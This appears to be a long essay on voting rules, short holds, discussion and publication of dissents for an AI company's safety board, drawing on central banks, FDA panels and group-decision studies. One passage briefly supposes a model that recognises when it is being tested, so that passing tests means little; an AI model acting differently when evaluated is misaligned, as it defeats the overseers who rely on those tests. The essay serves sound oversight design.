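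A vacancy can also leave a commission with an even number of members. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has five seats, but one was empty in September 2021 when it considered new bidding rules for PJM, the largest US grid operator. The members split two to two. By law, a proposal like PJM's takes effect after 60 days unless the commission acts, so the rules came into force without majority approval. A 2018 law requires each commissioner to explain their view in writing after such a deadlock and lets opponents go to court. A safety board could require written explanations too, because otherwise nobody has to give reasons for a decision made by default.

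The default also determines whether requiring a large majority makes a board stricter or more lenient. A five-member board that needs four votes to approve a release lets through 0.7% of unsafe models, while one that needs four votes to halt a release lets through 26%. A company could announce either as a demanding four-fifths rule, so the public would need to know whether the four votes are required to approve a release or to halt it.

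Absences can also change a rule's effect. If release needs four votes and one of the five members is ill, the other four must all agree, and the share of safe models they hold back rises from 26% to 59%. If release needs only a majority of those present, as decisions do at Meta's Oversight Board, three members could meet and release a model by two votes to one. A quorum prevents this. The Bank of England's committee needs six of its nine members present, and a safety board of five could reasonably require four, with a substitute for anyone who has a conflict of interest.

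### A short hold instead of a veto

Under a four-vote rule, any two members of a board of five can block a release for as long as they like. The board could instead let three votes decide but allow any two members to delay the release for a fixed time while staff gather more evidence.

Suppose two members use this power whenever the board votes three to two for release. Staff then run one more test, which is right 80% of the time and doesn't share the earlier tests' weaknesses, and the board follows its result.

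| Rule for a board of five | Unsafe models released | Safe models held after the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Three votes release | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Three votes release, but two members can order one more test | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Four votes release, so two members have a veto | 0.7% | 26.3% |

The short hold prevents most of the wrongful releases that the veto would prevent and causes far fewer lasting wrongful holds, but it delays the release of about 16% of safe models. The benefit comes entirely from the new test. If staff only repeat the old tests, or if members spend two weeks restating their positions, the board delays the release without learning anything.

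The hold has to be short. If 10% of models are unsafe, holding every model that gets a three-to-two vote for release would delay 36 safe models for each unsafe one. At the invented cost of $100 million a week for each safe model, those delays would cost $3.6 billion a week, while one wrongful release has an expected cost of $10 billion. Even if the extra testing always exposed the danger, a hold of more than about three weeks would cost more than it saved. A board that expects to see more dangerous models, or has reason to distrust its first round of tests, could allow a longer hold.

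On a board of five, it is sensible to require two members to delay a release. If one were enough, at least one member would have grounds to delay 67% of safe models, and managers would soon treat the hold as part of the normal schedule. With two, the figure is 26%, including the few models that would fail to get a majority for release anyway.

Some central banks have had similar rules for delaying decisions, although the rules gave this power to governments rather than to a minority of the committee. Until Germany prepared to join the euro, its federal government could make the Bundesbank postpone a decision for up to two weeks, but it never formally used the power. Government representatives at the Bank of Japan can only request a postponement, and the bank's policy board votes on whether to agree. They requested one in August 2000, when the board was about to end its policy of near-zero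 interest rates. The board refused and raised the rate, but the economy weakened and the board returned to near-zero rates within eight months. Waiting until the next meeting might not have changed anyone's mind. Still, the power to request a delay would be of little use to a minority on a safety board if the majority could refuse, so the hold should take effect automatically.

The hold also needs limits, or two determined members could keep renewing it and effectively veto the release. The two members could use it once for each model and would have to state in writing what test or information they want and what result would satisfy them. When the time runs out, the board would vote again and three votes would decide. Managers might try to wait out the hold by delivering the evidence late, so the time limit should start only when staff have what they need to run the test. The model should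 stay unreleased until the board has seen the result.

A short hold suits a model that the company runs on its own computers, because the company can restrict or withdraw access if the majority turns out to be wrong. It can't take back published model weights. A wrong decision to publish them does more harm, and the harm lasts longer, so there is a good case for requiring four of five votes however long the board has already waited.

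## Does discussion before the vote improve the decision?

Board members read the reports, meet and argue, and some of them change their minds before they vote. The calculations behind a voting rule leave this out, because they treat each member's judgment as fixed. Discussion can correct a member's misreading of a test result, but it can also lead a member to drop a well-founded worry.

Much of the best evidence on which of these is more common comes from experiments about interest rates. A 1999 survey found that 79 of 88 central banks set rates by committee, but nobody had much proof that committees did it better than one person.

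### Students in charge of an economy

The economist Alan Blinder served as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve in the 1990s and came away thinking that committees were slow to act. To test this, Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, had 20 groups of five Princeton students, all of whom had taken a course in macroeconomics, manage a simulated economy.

Each game lasted 20 simulated quarters. In one of the first ten quarters, chosen at random, a lasting shock pushed unemployment up or down, while smaller random changes made the shock hard to spot. The players had to notice it and adjust the interest rate to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%. They started each quarter with 100 points and lost one point for every tenth of a percentage point they were off either target. Each student played 20 games alone and 20 with the group, whose members could talk as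 much as they liked.

Groups scored 88.3 on average and individuals 85.3, a gain of 3.5%. The first rate change went in the wrong direction in 9.5% of games for groups and 15.7% for individuals. Groups reacted about 2.3 quarters after the shock and individuals about 2.5, a difference that could easily be chance. This lag measures how much data the players needed, and the researchers didn't time the discussions themselves. In a second experiment, students guessed the main color of balls in an electronic urn, and the gain from working in groups was 3.7%. The version published in 2005, *Are two heads better than one?*, reports the same main findings.

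The groups did more than average their members' opinions. Blinder and Morgan checked whether a group's results matched those of its average, median or best player, and none predicted them well. But the discussions ended quickly. In the urn experiment, once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always agreed too, at once, even when the group needed only a majority.

*Committees Versus Individuals*, by the Bank of England economists Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), reports a much larger gain. In their experiment, 170 students at the London School of Economics did a similar task, both alone and in 34 committees of five. In committee rounds, the computer set the interest rate at the median of the five votes. Committees scored 68 on average and individuals 41. This comparison overstates the committees' advantage a little, because the individual average includes the early rounds,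 when students were still learning the game. When students played alone again at the end, they averaged 51, and the committees' average was about a third higher than that.

Part of the gain came from outvoting weak players, since one or two extreme votes have little effect on a median. The rest seems to have come from members learning from one another.

Discussion apparently didn't improve the committees' decisions. Each committee played some rounds in silence, seeing only how the other members had voted, and some with free discussion. They scored 69 in the silent rounds and 67 in the rounds with discussion, which is no real difference.

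This result is only limited evidence against discussion. All five students saw the same figures for inflation and output, so they had few facts to tell each other. They also got a score after each of the 40 decisions in a stage, so they could see who was voting sensibly and copy them. A safety board may wait years to learn whether releasing a model was a mistake, and it may never learn whether holding one back was. Its members have to judge one another's reasons instead. Lombardelli and colleagues thought discussion would probably be worth more in real policymaking.

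Discussion helped in Goeree and Yariv's jar experiments, where each person had seen a different ball. It should therefore be most useful to a board whose members know different things, but groups are bad at bringing up information that only some members have.

### The facts that nobody mentions

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student body president. One candidate was clearly the best on the full list of facts. When every member read the full list, 83% of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each member read only some of the best candidate's good points and only some of a rival's bad points, an arrangement psychologists call a hidden profile. The four members still had all the facts between them, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate.

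Simple probability partly explains why discussion can fail to bring out facts that only one member knows. Suppose each member of a board of five has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all five know will come up 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), but a fact that only one knows will come up 40% of the time. Social pressure widens this gap, because people find it easier to agree about something everyone has read than to introduce something nobody else can confirm.

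In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of groups with a "hidden profile", where members must pool what each of them knows to find the best answer. Across more than 3,000 groups, those with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than those whose members all had the full information. An earlier meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch found that teams share information most readily when their members already know the same things and so have the least need to share. It also found that teams shared more when the discussion was structured.

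Most participants in these studies were students who had just met, but James Larson and colleagues found the same habit in hospital teams in the 1990s. A resident, an intern and a medical student each watched a slightly different interview with a patient, then discussed the diagnosis. The teams were more likely to mention the symptoms that all three members had seen, and they mentioned them earlier.

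A safety board is likely to have this problem because its members will all have read the same staff reports. Suppose one member used to run computer systems for a hospital and knows that hospitals take months to install a security fix. That fact could matter more than anything in the reports when the board decides how long to restrict a hacking model, but the member may never mention it, perhaps because the board discusses only the Safeguards Report.

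Early disagreement seems to protect groups from overlooking facts that only some members know. In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave groups of three hidden profiles, tasks in which members have to pool what each of them knows to identify the best candidate. They varied which candidates the members preferred at the start. Groups that began divided found the best candidate much more often than groups that began in agreement, even when nobody had started with the right answer. People who disagree have to give reasons, and doing so brings out the facts that others are missing.

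Discussion can also make a group more extreme when its members start on the same side. In a 1961 experiment, James Stoner found that groups often settled on riskier choices than their members had favored on their own. Later studies found that groups became more cautious if their members leaned that way at the start. Members hear more arguments for the side that most of them already support, and some take a stronger position to impress the others.

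In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie studied how discussion changed the opinions of 63 adults from two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative. Participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. The liberal groups generally became more liberal and the conservative ones more conservative, and the views within each group became more alike. Sunstein and other colleagues found a related pattern among American appeals judges, who tend to vote more ideologically when all three judges on a panel were appointed by presidents of the same party.

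By the same logic, discussion could make a safety board of people from the AI industry more relaxed about a release, and a board of the industry's critics stricter. Meeting rules cannot fully make up for a board whose members all think alike.

### How much does the chair decide?

The chair usually sets the agenda, proposes the decision and sums up what others have said. In *Monetary Policy by Committee* (2010), Alessandro Riboni and Francisco Ruge-Murcia tried to measure how much the chair's role matters by building four mathematical models of a committee that sets interest rates. In one, the chair dictates the rate. In another, the chair controls which proposal members vote on. In a third, a simple majority decides, so the committee adopts the median member's preferred rate. In the last, the consensus model, any change needs a supermajority.

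The consensus model fitted actual interest rate decisions better than the other models at all five central banks studied: the Federal Reserve, the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, the Bank of Canada and Sweden's Riksbank. This was true even though the banks' formal rules differ a great deal. For example, the Bank of England decides by majority, and the Bank of Canada doesn't take formal votes.

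Under the consensus model, a committee changes interest rates later and by less than its median member would like, because it needs more reluctant members to agree. If a safety board adopts the same unwritten rule, the effect will depend on what members regard as "no change". The rule favors a hold if their starting point is that the model is unreleased, and release if it is management's planned launch date. The chair can choose the starting point without anyone noticing, by asking either "does anyone object?" or "are we satisfied?"

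A chair who proposes only what most colleagues will accept would leave much the same record as a weak chair, so the finding doesn't show that chairs are weak. Henry Chappell, Rob Roy McGregor and Todd Vermilyea used records of the Fed's discussions in the 1970s to estimate that the views of its chairman, Arthur Burns, carried nearly half the weight in the committee's decisions. Ellen Meade found in transcripts from Alan Greenspan's time as chairman that members disagreed with his proposals about 30% of the time in discussion, but fewer than 10% of their votes were dissents.

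When Alan Greenspan chaired the Federal Reserve, he usually gave his own recommendation first when the committee discussed what to do. At the Bank of England, the governor usually speaks last, and in August 2005 Mervyn King became the first governor to lose a vote. Members' willingness to outvote their leader probably depends more on custom than on speaking order, since the Bank's members expect to answer individually for their votes while the Fed has long valued unity.

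A strong chair may not help a board decide better. In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan repeated their interest rate game at Berkeley, giving some groups a designated leader and others none. The groups without leaders did as well or better, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Groups of eight did only very slightly better than groups of four, so a small board need not worry much about its size. The 200 participants were undergraduates, according to Newswise's *Study suggests role of chief economist may be inflated*, and none of them had to keep a board working together for years, which is a large part of a real chair's job.

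### Who votes first?

Until 1 August 2007, members of the FDA's advisory panels voted aloud in turn. The chair picked someone to start, and each member announced and explained their vote before the next one spoke. The FDA worried that later voters were copying earlier ones. Since then, members have voted simultaneously by pressing buttons, and they explain their votes only after seeing the count.

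Copying other members' votes can be reasonable for each member and still make the board's decisions worse. Suppose a board has five members who are each right 80% of the time and vote in turn. A member who sees two more votes on one side than the other has good reason to join that side, whatever they think themselves. If everyone does this, the board releases 7.3% of unsafe models, only slightly more than the 5.8% it would release if members voted independently. But unanimous votes, which would give the board the most confidence, become much less reliable. The board now releases 4% of unsafe models unanimously, compared with 0.03% under independent voting, because two early mistakes are enough for the rest to follow. If 10% of models are unsafe, a model that passes 5–0 now has about a 1 in 145 chance of being unsafe, rather than 1 in 9,000.

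*Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, by Newham and Midjord, uses the FDA's change to estimate how often panelists followed earlier votes against their own assessment. It estimates that about half were willing to do so, but that herding occurred in about 9% of sequential votes, because the earlier votes usually agreed with the panelist's own assessment.

A more recent study of 563 panel meetings between 1999 and 2016, *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, suggests that the new procedure affected the discussion even more than the vote. The share of votes that were unanimous fell from about 45% to 26% after the change, or to 32% after adjustment for differences in the products, questions and panel members.

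Under the old procedure, a member could stay quiet during the discussion and learn what colleagues thought during the vote. Once everyone voted at the same time, a member who wanted to know had to ask beforehand. The transcripts fit this explanation. Speaking time became more even, and the share of questions that members addressed to each other rose from 8% to 10%. Using software that places words with similar meanings close together, the researchers also found that a typical meeting covered a wider range of subjects. This broader discussion accounted for slightly more than half of the fall in unanimous votes.

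The panels may also have given better advice after the change. Of the drugs that they recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of 70 from before the change later left the market because they were unsafe or ineffective, compared with 5 of 145 from after it. Of the drugs that went on sale without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, 14 of 43 from before the change later needed one, compared with 6 of 68 from after it. The panels recommended 72% of drugs under the new procedure and 67% under the old, so they hadn't simply become stricter.

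These numbers need some caution, partly because the older drugs had more time to reveal their problems. After adjusting for this, the researchers still found a fall in new boxed warnings, but the other differences were too uncertain to support a conclusion. Every panel switched on the same day, so there was no control group. The FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest, and Congress gave it new powers over drug safety in the same year. The study offers evidence about approving bad drugs, which is like a safety board wrongly releasing a model. It can't show whether the panels turned down more good drugs, which is like wrongly holding a model back, because those drugs rarely reached patients.

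Voting at the same time doesn't remove the effect of speaking order. RAPS (2013), a professional society for people who work in medical regulation, reported on a study by David Broniatowski and Christopher Magee of the FDA's panel on heart devices. In split votes, members assigned to speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted simultaneously or in sequence. Copying earlier votes wouldn't explain this, since it would put late voters in the majority. Perhaps the early speakers had already persuaded most of the panel, and members had stopped changing their minds by the time later speakers objected. The study covers a single panel, but a safety board could easily apply the finding by asking the member with the most serious doubts to speak early.

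### The Fed's anonymous forecasts

Members can also write down their views before anyone can influence them. The best-known example is the Fed's dot plot, a chart it has published four times a year since 2012. Each dot anonymously shows where one of up to 19 policymakers thinks interest rates should be at the end of a given year.

In June 2026 the Federal Reserve's dot chart showed disagreement about future rates that the unanimous vote did not, which is what a safety board would want from such a chart. Kevin Warsh, who had just become chairman, organised unanimous agreement on a shortened policy statement (The Business Times, *Kevin Warsh kicks off US Fed chief tenure with sweeping review*, 2026). Yet the dots from the same meeting were evenly split. Nine policymakers thought they would need to raise rates that year, eight expected to leave them alone and one wanted a cut (Saphir, *Fed chief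 Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*, 2026). The two results are compatible because the statement was about that day's rate and the dots were about the end of the year.

Warsh did not submit a dot. He has long argued that such forecasts tie policymakers to a path even when the economy changes, and he set up a task force to review them and the Fed's other communications. The Federal Reserve (2026) still published projections in September, again without his. The dot plot's future was still undecided at the end of November, according to 金融界's *美联储审视点阵图，学者建议改用12个月滚动预测* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site.

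Some complaints about the Fed's dot plot wouldn't apply to a safety board. Hoffman (2026) argued in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them* that the chart is more trouble than it is worth, partly because the Fed forecasts badly. A board would mainly use its members' estimates to find out where they disagree, and even inaccurate estimates can show that. It could also keep the estimates private, so that investors wouldn't treat them as promises.

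As Saphir noted, the Federal Reserve's dot plot doesn't connect a policymaker's view on interest rates with the same person's forecasts for inflation and jobs. So a reader can't tell whether two policymakers differ because they expect different inflation or because they would respond to it differently. A board that collected only votes for "release" or "hold" would have the same problem, so each member's sheet should include both an estimate of the risk and the most risk that member would accept.

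The other complaint is that the Fed forecasts to the end of the year. Jon Hilsenrath, a visiting scholar at Duke University, told it to forecast 12 months ahead each time instead. According to 金融界, he counted 39 important turning points in Fed policy since 2007, about two-thirds of them in the last months of a year. He thinks a fixed date starts to look like a deadline as it approaches. If a safety board asks about the risk "by December" for one model in March and another in October, the answers won't be comparable, so asking about the risk "in the first year after release" works better.

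### Techniques for a board meeting

Nobody has published a test of any of these techniques on an AI safety board, so the grades below reflect how well each one has worked elsewhere.

| Technique | Evidence | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes at the same moment | Fairly good | Real FDA panels, without a control group |
| Members write sealed estimates before discussion | Fair | Mostly students, with some experts |
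| Members estimate again after new evidence | Fair | Mostly students, with some experts |
| The board assigns someone to criticise the proposal | Weak | Students, employees and managers |
| The chair speaks last | Weak | One FDA panel and some students, with no direct test |

A five-member board can vote simultaneously using only slips of paper. The FDA's panelists were outside experts who met for a day, whereas members of a company's board have to keep working together. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* suggests that disagreeing may have worse consequences for members of a permanent body, which would make simultaneous voting more valuable there, but its data can't confirm this.

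The evidence for sealed estimates comes largely from the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. In Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of the experiments, Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. They were also more accurate than a simple average of people's first answers in 12 of 16 studies.

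It also matters when the board opens the estimates. Andreas Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who learned each other's preferences at the start of a discussion paid less attention to the facts that came up later, and made worse decisions. Before the meeting, each board member could therefore give a secretary a sheet with their estimate and one relevant fact that colleagues may not know. The members would discuss those facts first and see the estimates only afterwards. On a board of five, people will often guess who wrote what, so anonymity protects them less than it does at the Fed. The sheets still help, because a member who has written down 4% will find it harder to pretend, even to themselves, that they had always thought 1%.

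A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the proposal, whatever they personally believe. Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues tested this in 2002 with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups that agreed at the start mostly asked for information that supported their choice. A devil's advocate reduced this bias, but including someone who really disagreed reduced it more. Charlan Nemeth's experiments with students also suggest that real dissent works better, and she warned that hearing a staged objection may make people more certain that they were right. If a board member has real doubts, the board should give that person time and staff support instead of appointing a devil's advocate. Appointing one makes most sense when all the sealed estimates agree, because nobody else on the board will make the opposing case.

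The advice that a chair should speak last rests on indirect evidence. If early speakers have more influence, a chair who already has the most influence should wait. Irving Janis, who studied foreign policy disasters, also found that close-knit groups under a strong leader could make decisions that most members didn't support, especially when they were short of time. Having the chair speak last has almost no downside, so a board can reasonably adopt the practice without waiting for proof. However, it defeats the purpose if the chair lobbies members before the meeting.

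The value of a second round of estimates depends on what happens between the rounds. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 Swiss students factual questions and let some of them see the others' answers before answering again. Those students' estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's accuracy did not improve. A board that repeats its estimates after another hour of discussion may also see its members converge and grow more confident, and mistake this for progress.

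New evidence can bring members' estimates closer together even if no one persuades anyone else. Suppose one member thinks a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, another thinks 50%, and staff run a new test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the model passes, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability) lowers the first member's estimate to about 3% and the second's to 20%. If it also passes a second, independent test of the same quality, the estimates fall to about 0.7% and 6%. The gap between them has then shrunk from 40 percentage points to about five.

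A test brings two members' estimates closer together only if both trust it. If one suspects that the model recognises when it is being tested, a pass is very weak evidence to them, and their estimate may still be 50% after ten passes. Before staff spend two weeks on the test, the board should ask each member to write down what their estimate would be if the model passed and if it failed. If a member writes the same number twice, staff need to design a different test.

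## What happens when votes and dissents are published?

A board member who privately puts a model's risk at 4% may write a different number if investors, journalists and possible employers will read it. Publishing votes and dissents (recorded votes or opinions against the decision) can push members to prepare better, because outsiders can later check what they said. It can also tempt them to hide disagreement or feign it. No AI company appears to publish its safety board's votes or dissents, so most of the evidence comes from central banks, which vary widely in how much they publish.

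### What central banks reveal

| Central bank | With the decision | Later |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve | Names and votes, with what each dissenter preferred | Minutes after three weeks, transcripts after five years |
| Bank of England | Names and votes, with a short statement by each member | Transcripts of part of the meeting after eight years |
| Reserve Bank of Australia | The number of votes on each side, without names | Minutes after two weeks |
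| European Central Bank | The decision and the president's explanation, but no votes | A summary without names after about four weeks |

When the Fed announces a decision, it says what a dissenter wanted but seldom why, so dissenters often publish their own explanations a few days later. At the Bank of England, members of the majority have to explain their votes too. Their individual statements have appeared in the minutes since November 2025.

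Australia's central bank began publishing vote counts in 2025, when a new board took over setting interest rates. That July the board surprised most forecasters by leaving rates unchanged. It announced that the vote was six to three but didn't name the dissenters.

The European Central Bank has a particular reason to keep individual votes secret. Its Governing Council includes the governor of each euro country's central bank. If votes were published, a government could see whether its own governor had voted for what suited the country, and could press the governor to do so. Secrecy protects governors from that pressure, but it also prevents the public from checking whether they have given in to it.

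Even named votes understate disagreement. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared what members of the Fed's committee said between 1989 and 1997 with how they voted. Voting members spoke against Alan Greenspan's proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time and formally dissented in 7.5% of votes. Non-voting officials spoke against it 19.3% of the time. Meade suggests that members may have dissented formally only when they disagreed strongly, perhaps because they thought frequent dissents would weaken the Fed. These percentages come from a corrected table. The faulty original was the source of the often-quoted finding that members disagreed with Greenspan about 30% of the time.

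*How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2025), a study of transcripts from 1966 to 1990, found that members who wanted a very different rate from the one chosen were only somewhat more likely to dissent. A safety board's 5–0 vote would therefore be weak evidence that all five members were comfortable with a release.

### Do dissents predict the next decision?

In 2004 the economist Petra Gerlach-Kristen tested whether outsiders could learn anything new from dissents on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee. For each meeting in the committee's early years, she calculated the "skew", which is the average interest rate members voted for minus the rate the majority chose. A positive skew means the minority wanted a higher rate. The skew helped predict the next change in rates, even after she allowed for what financial markets already expected. Markets also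 seemed to react when the Bank published the votes.

The Bank's vote in November 2025 shows how the measure works. Five members voted to keep the rate at 4% and four to cut it to 3.75%. The average vote was 3.89%, so the skew was −0.11, which pointed to a cut. The committee made that cut at its next meeting, in December, again by five votes to four.

*Predicting Bank of England's asset purchase decisions with MPC voting records* found a similar pattern in the Bank's decisions to buy bonds to stimulate the economy. When a minority voted to buy more, the committee was more likely to do so at its next meeting. When a minority voted for a higher interest rate, further purchases became less likely.

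A dissent can predict the next decision without being right. Central banks usually change rates in small steps, so a member who wants a large rise will often dissent and then see the committee raise rates a few weeks later, whether or not the rise was wise.

A safety board's dissents would probably be harder to use in this way, because the board reviews a different model each time. But some worries recur. If two members dissent because the company's monitors miss too much, and the next model relies on the same monitors, customers and regulators could reasonably expect a longer review. Nobody could test the pattern statistically for a long time, because a board with four contested releases a year would need a decade to produce 40 votes.

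### The transcripts that the Fed had kept

The best evidence on how publication changes a discussion comes from an unplanned change at the Fed. Staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and most members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Greenspan revealed that typed transcripts still existed. The Fed quickly agreed to release them with a five-year delay, and members assumed it would release future ones too.

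Greenspan warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Because the old transcripts survived, researchers could compare how the same people spoke before and after they learned that the public would read their words.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and Stasavage recorded whether each member of the Fed's rate-setting committee spoke against Greenspan's proposal at meetings from 1989 to 1997. Members were less likely to challenge him after the Fed decided in 1993 to release meeting transcripts, even when the analysis accounted for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts. As a check, they ran the same test on formal votes. The Fed had always published those, so releasing transcripts shouldn't have affected them, and they found no effect.

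The raw numbers are less tidy. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, used the same data but left out 1993:

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions from voting members | 325 | 320 |
| Spoken disagreements with Greenspan's rate | 48 | 27 |
| Formal dissents | 35 | 13 |

Spoken disagreement fell from about 15% of opinions to 8%, but formal dissents fell even more sharply. Votes were public in both periods, so something besides the transcripts probably reduced disagreement on the committee. Meade and Stasavage adjusted for the economy, which addresses part of this problem but can't rule out every other cause.

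Another explanation for the quieter meetings, from Swank and colleagues, is that members had moved their arguments elsewhere. The governors work together in Washington, while the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks travel in for meetings. Governors' spoken disagreements fell from 17 to 5, but presidents' fell only from 31 to 22. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan used to visit governors privately before meetings and later shared his views with them the day before. Meyer described those earlier sessions, which presidents did not attend, as the real exchange of ideas.

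A board of five could move its debate out of the meeting even more easily, since three members could form a majority over the phone. If it published full transcripts, outsiders might be reading a staged discussion of a decision that members had already made.

### More preparation and more conformity

Publication may also make people prepare more thoroughly. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) tested this using software that estimates how much of each person's speech concerns each topic. It compared the four years before November 1993 with the four years after, for the 19 members serving at the time.

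In the part of the meeting where members debated interest rates, they spoke about 30% more words on average but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They also used 45% more numbers. Members seem to have replaced some of their conversation with prepared speeches.

These averages could be misleading, because the economy was changing too. The Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions. So the researchers compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. The public knew less about newcomers' abilities, so newcomers had more to gain or lose from being quoted. The table shows how much more a newcomer's behavior changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before publication.

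| What changed for newcomers, relative to veterans | Size |
|---|---|
| Numbers used when discussing the economy | +48% |
| Statements made when debating interest rates | −34% |
| Questions asked when debating interest rates | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not disagreeing with Greenspan | +3.5% |

When the committee discussed the economy, a part of the meeting for which members prepared in advance, newcomers also raised subjects that their colleagues hadn't. But in the debate on Greenspan's proposal, newcomers raised a narrower range of subjects and disagreed less. The estimated chance of disagreeing with him didn't clearly change for the committee as a whole.

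Hansen and colleagues then looked at whose subjects other members later took up. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, especially over what Greenspan talked about. The researchers concluded that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. That is a fair reading, although getting the chairman to discuss a subject doesn't necessarily lead him to set a better interest rate.

In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tried to measure the quality of the advice itself, using 5,570 recommendations by 102 committee members at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. After 1993, governors' rate of disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points, from 29%, and presidents' rate fell by less. Yet the researchers estimate that publication made a typical recommendation more likely to be correct.

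They attribute this to members hiding their biases. A member known for always wanting higher rates looks more expert by sometimes recommending lower ones, and a member known for wanting lower rates has the opposite incentive. Publication therefore brought both members' recommendations closer to what an unbiased expert would advise.

Nobody can look up which recommendations were correct, so this result depends heavily on a mathematical model. The model assumes that the economy is in either a boom or a recession, and infers which partly from the recommendations. It also treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. In the model, publication improved advice in recessions and made it worse in booms. A safety board that considers a wrongful release much worse than a wrongful hold would need to know which of those errors publication reduces, which it can't learn from a study of interest rates.

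The study also found that the presidents' recommendations followed unemployment in their own regions more closely once their words were going to be public. They may have been speaking partly to an audience at home. A safety board member who comes from a campaign group or a cybersecurity company could have similarly divided loyalties.

The comparison between newcomers and veterans is probably the most useful part of this research for a new safety board. OpenAI's committee was formed only in 2024, so none of its members has a long public record of judging releases. If they respond as the Fed's newcomers did, publishing their discussions would lead them to read more before meetings and argue less during them.

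### Why experts feign unity

Frederick Schultz, a former vice chairman of the Fed, said his rule for dealing with disagreement was to "argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public." *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) explains mathematically why experts might follow this rule even if nobody tells them to.

Suppose outsiders think that each of two experts has a 50% chance of being competent. In the model, a competent expert always knows whether a project is good, while an incompetent one guesses at random. Two competent experts would never disagree, so a disagreement makes each expert look less competent. Outsiders should raise their estimate of the chance that each is competent to 60% if they learn that the two agreed, and lower it to 33% if they learn that the two disagreed. A disagreement hurts the reputation of even the expert who was right, because outsiders can't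 tell which one that was.

Keeping the votes secret doesn't remove the incentive. If a project needs both experts' approval and outsiders see only the decision, they know after an approval that the experts agreed, and each expert's standing rises to 60%. After a rejection, outsiders can't tell whether both experts opposed the project or the two disagreed, so each expert's standing falls to about 45%. Experts who care enough about their reputations will therefore approve some projects they privately think they should reject. On a safety board that needs a unanimous vote to release a model, the same incentive would favor release.

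The working paper *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005) adds that the members who care most about their reputations have the strongest reason to play down bad news during the discussion. If members can't distort what they know, the paper recommends requiring unanimity, because the member who cares least about reputation can then block the project. If they can distort it, the best voting rule also depends on how the rule affects what members are willing to tell one another.

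### Why they may dissent for show

Publication can produce too much dissent as well as too little. If outsiders expect weak experts to repeat the common view, a member who knows this can appear competent by voting against it. On a safety board whose members usually approve releases, casting the only vote to hold might earn someone a reputation for independence at little risk, because the release will go ahead anyway.

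Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, compared secret and public voting among members who want to appear competent. When outsiders see only the decision, members vote more often for the option that the voting rule already favors. For example, they vote against a reform more often if it needs a large majority. When outsiders can see individual votes, this effect disappears and the committee is more likely to accept reforms. Levy also found that secret voting can produce better decisions than public voting if the committee has the right voting rule.

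A safety board might need four of its five votes to release a model. If release counts as the reform, Levy's result suggests that secret votes would make the board even more reluctant to release than the rule is meant to make it. Visser and Swank's model suggests the opposite, because a release would show publicly that the members agreed.

The models disagree partly because they make different assumptions about committee members. In Visser and Swank's model, members can talk to one another but don't know how competent they are, while in Levy's they know their own ability but don't discuss the decision beforehand. Real board members talk and have some idea of their own ability, so theory can't predict which way secrecy would change their behavior. It does give a board good reason to choose its voting and publication rules together.

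### The Fed's dissents in 2025 and 2026

The Fed's recent meetings show that a published vote can reveal a lot, but that outsiders can easily misread it. In April 2026 the committee voted eight to four to keep its interest rate at 3.5% to 3.75%, with the most dissents since October 1992. But only one dissenter, Governor Stephen Miran, wanted to cut the rate. The other three, Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, accepted the rate but objected to a phrase in the announcement, according to Axios' *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades* (2026).

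The phrase was "additional adjustments". The Fed had cut rates late the previous year, so "additional" suggested that the next move would be another cut. The three thought it could just as well be a rise. Someone who saw only the tally might have concluded that a third of the committee opposed the rate, but 11 of the 12 voters accepted it.

Kevin Warsh was about to become Fed chairman, and President Donald Trump wanted rate cuts. Axios' *Kevin Warsh's challenges become clear after Fed chair Powell's last hurrah* read the dissents as a sign that Warsh would struggle to get cuts through the committee, and quoted an analyst who called them a clear message to him. A dissent can therefore be about the next decision as much as the current one.

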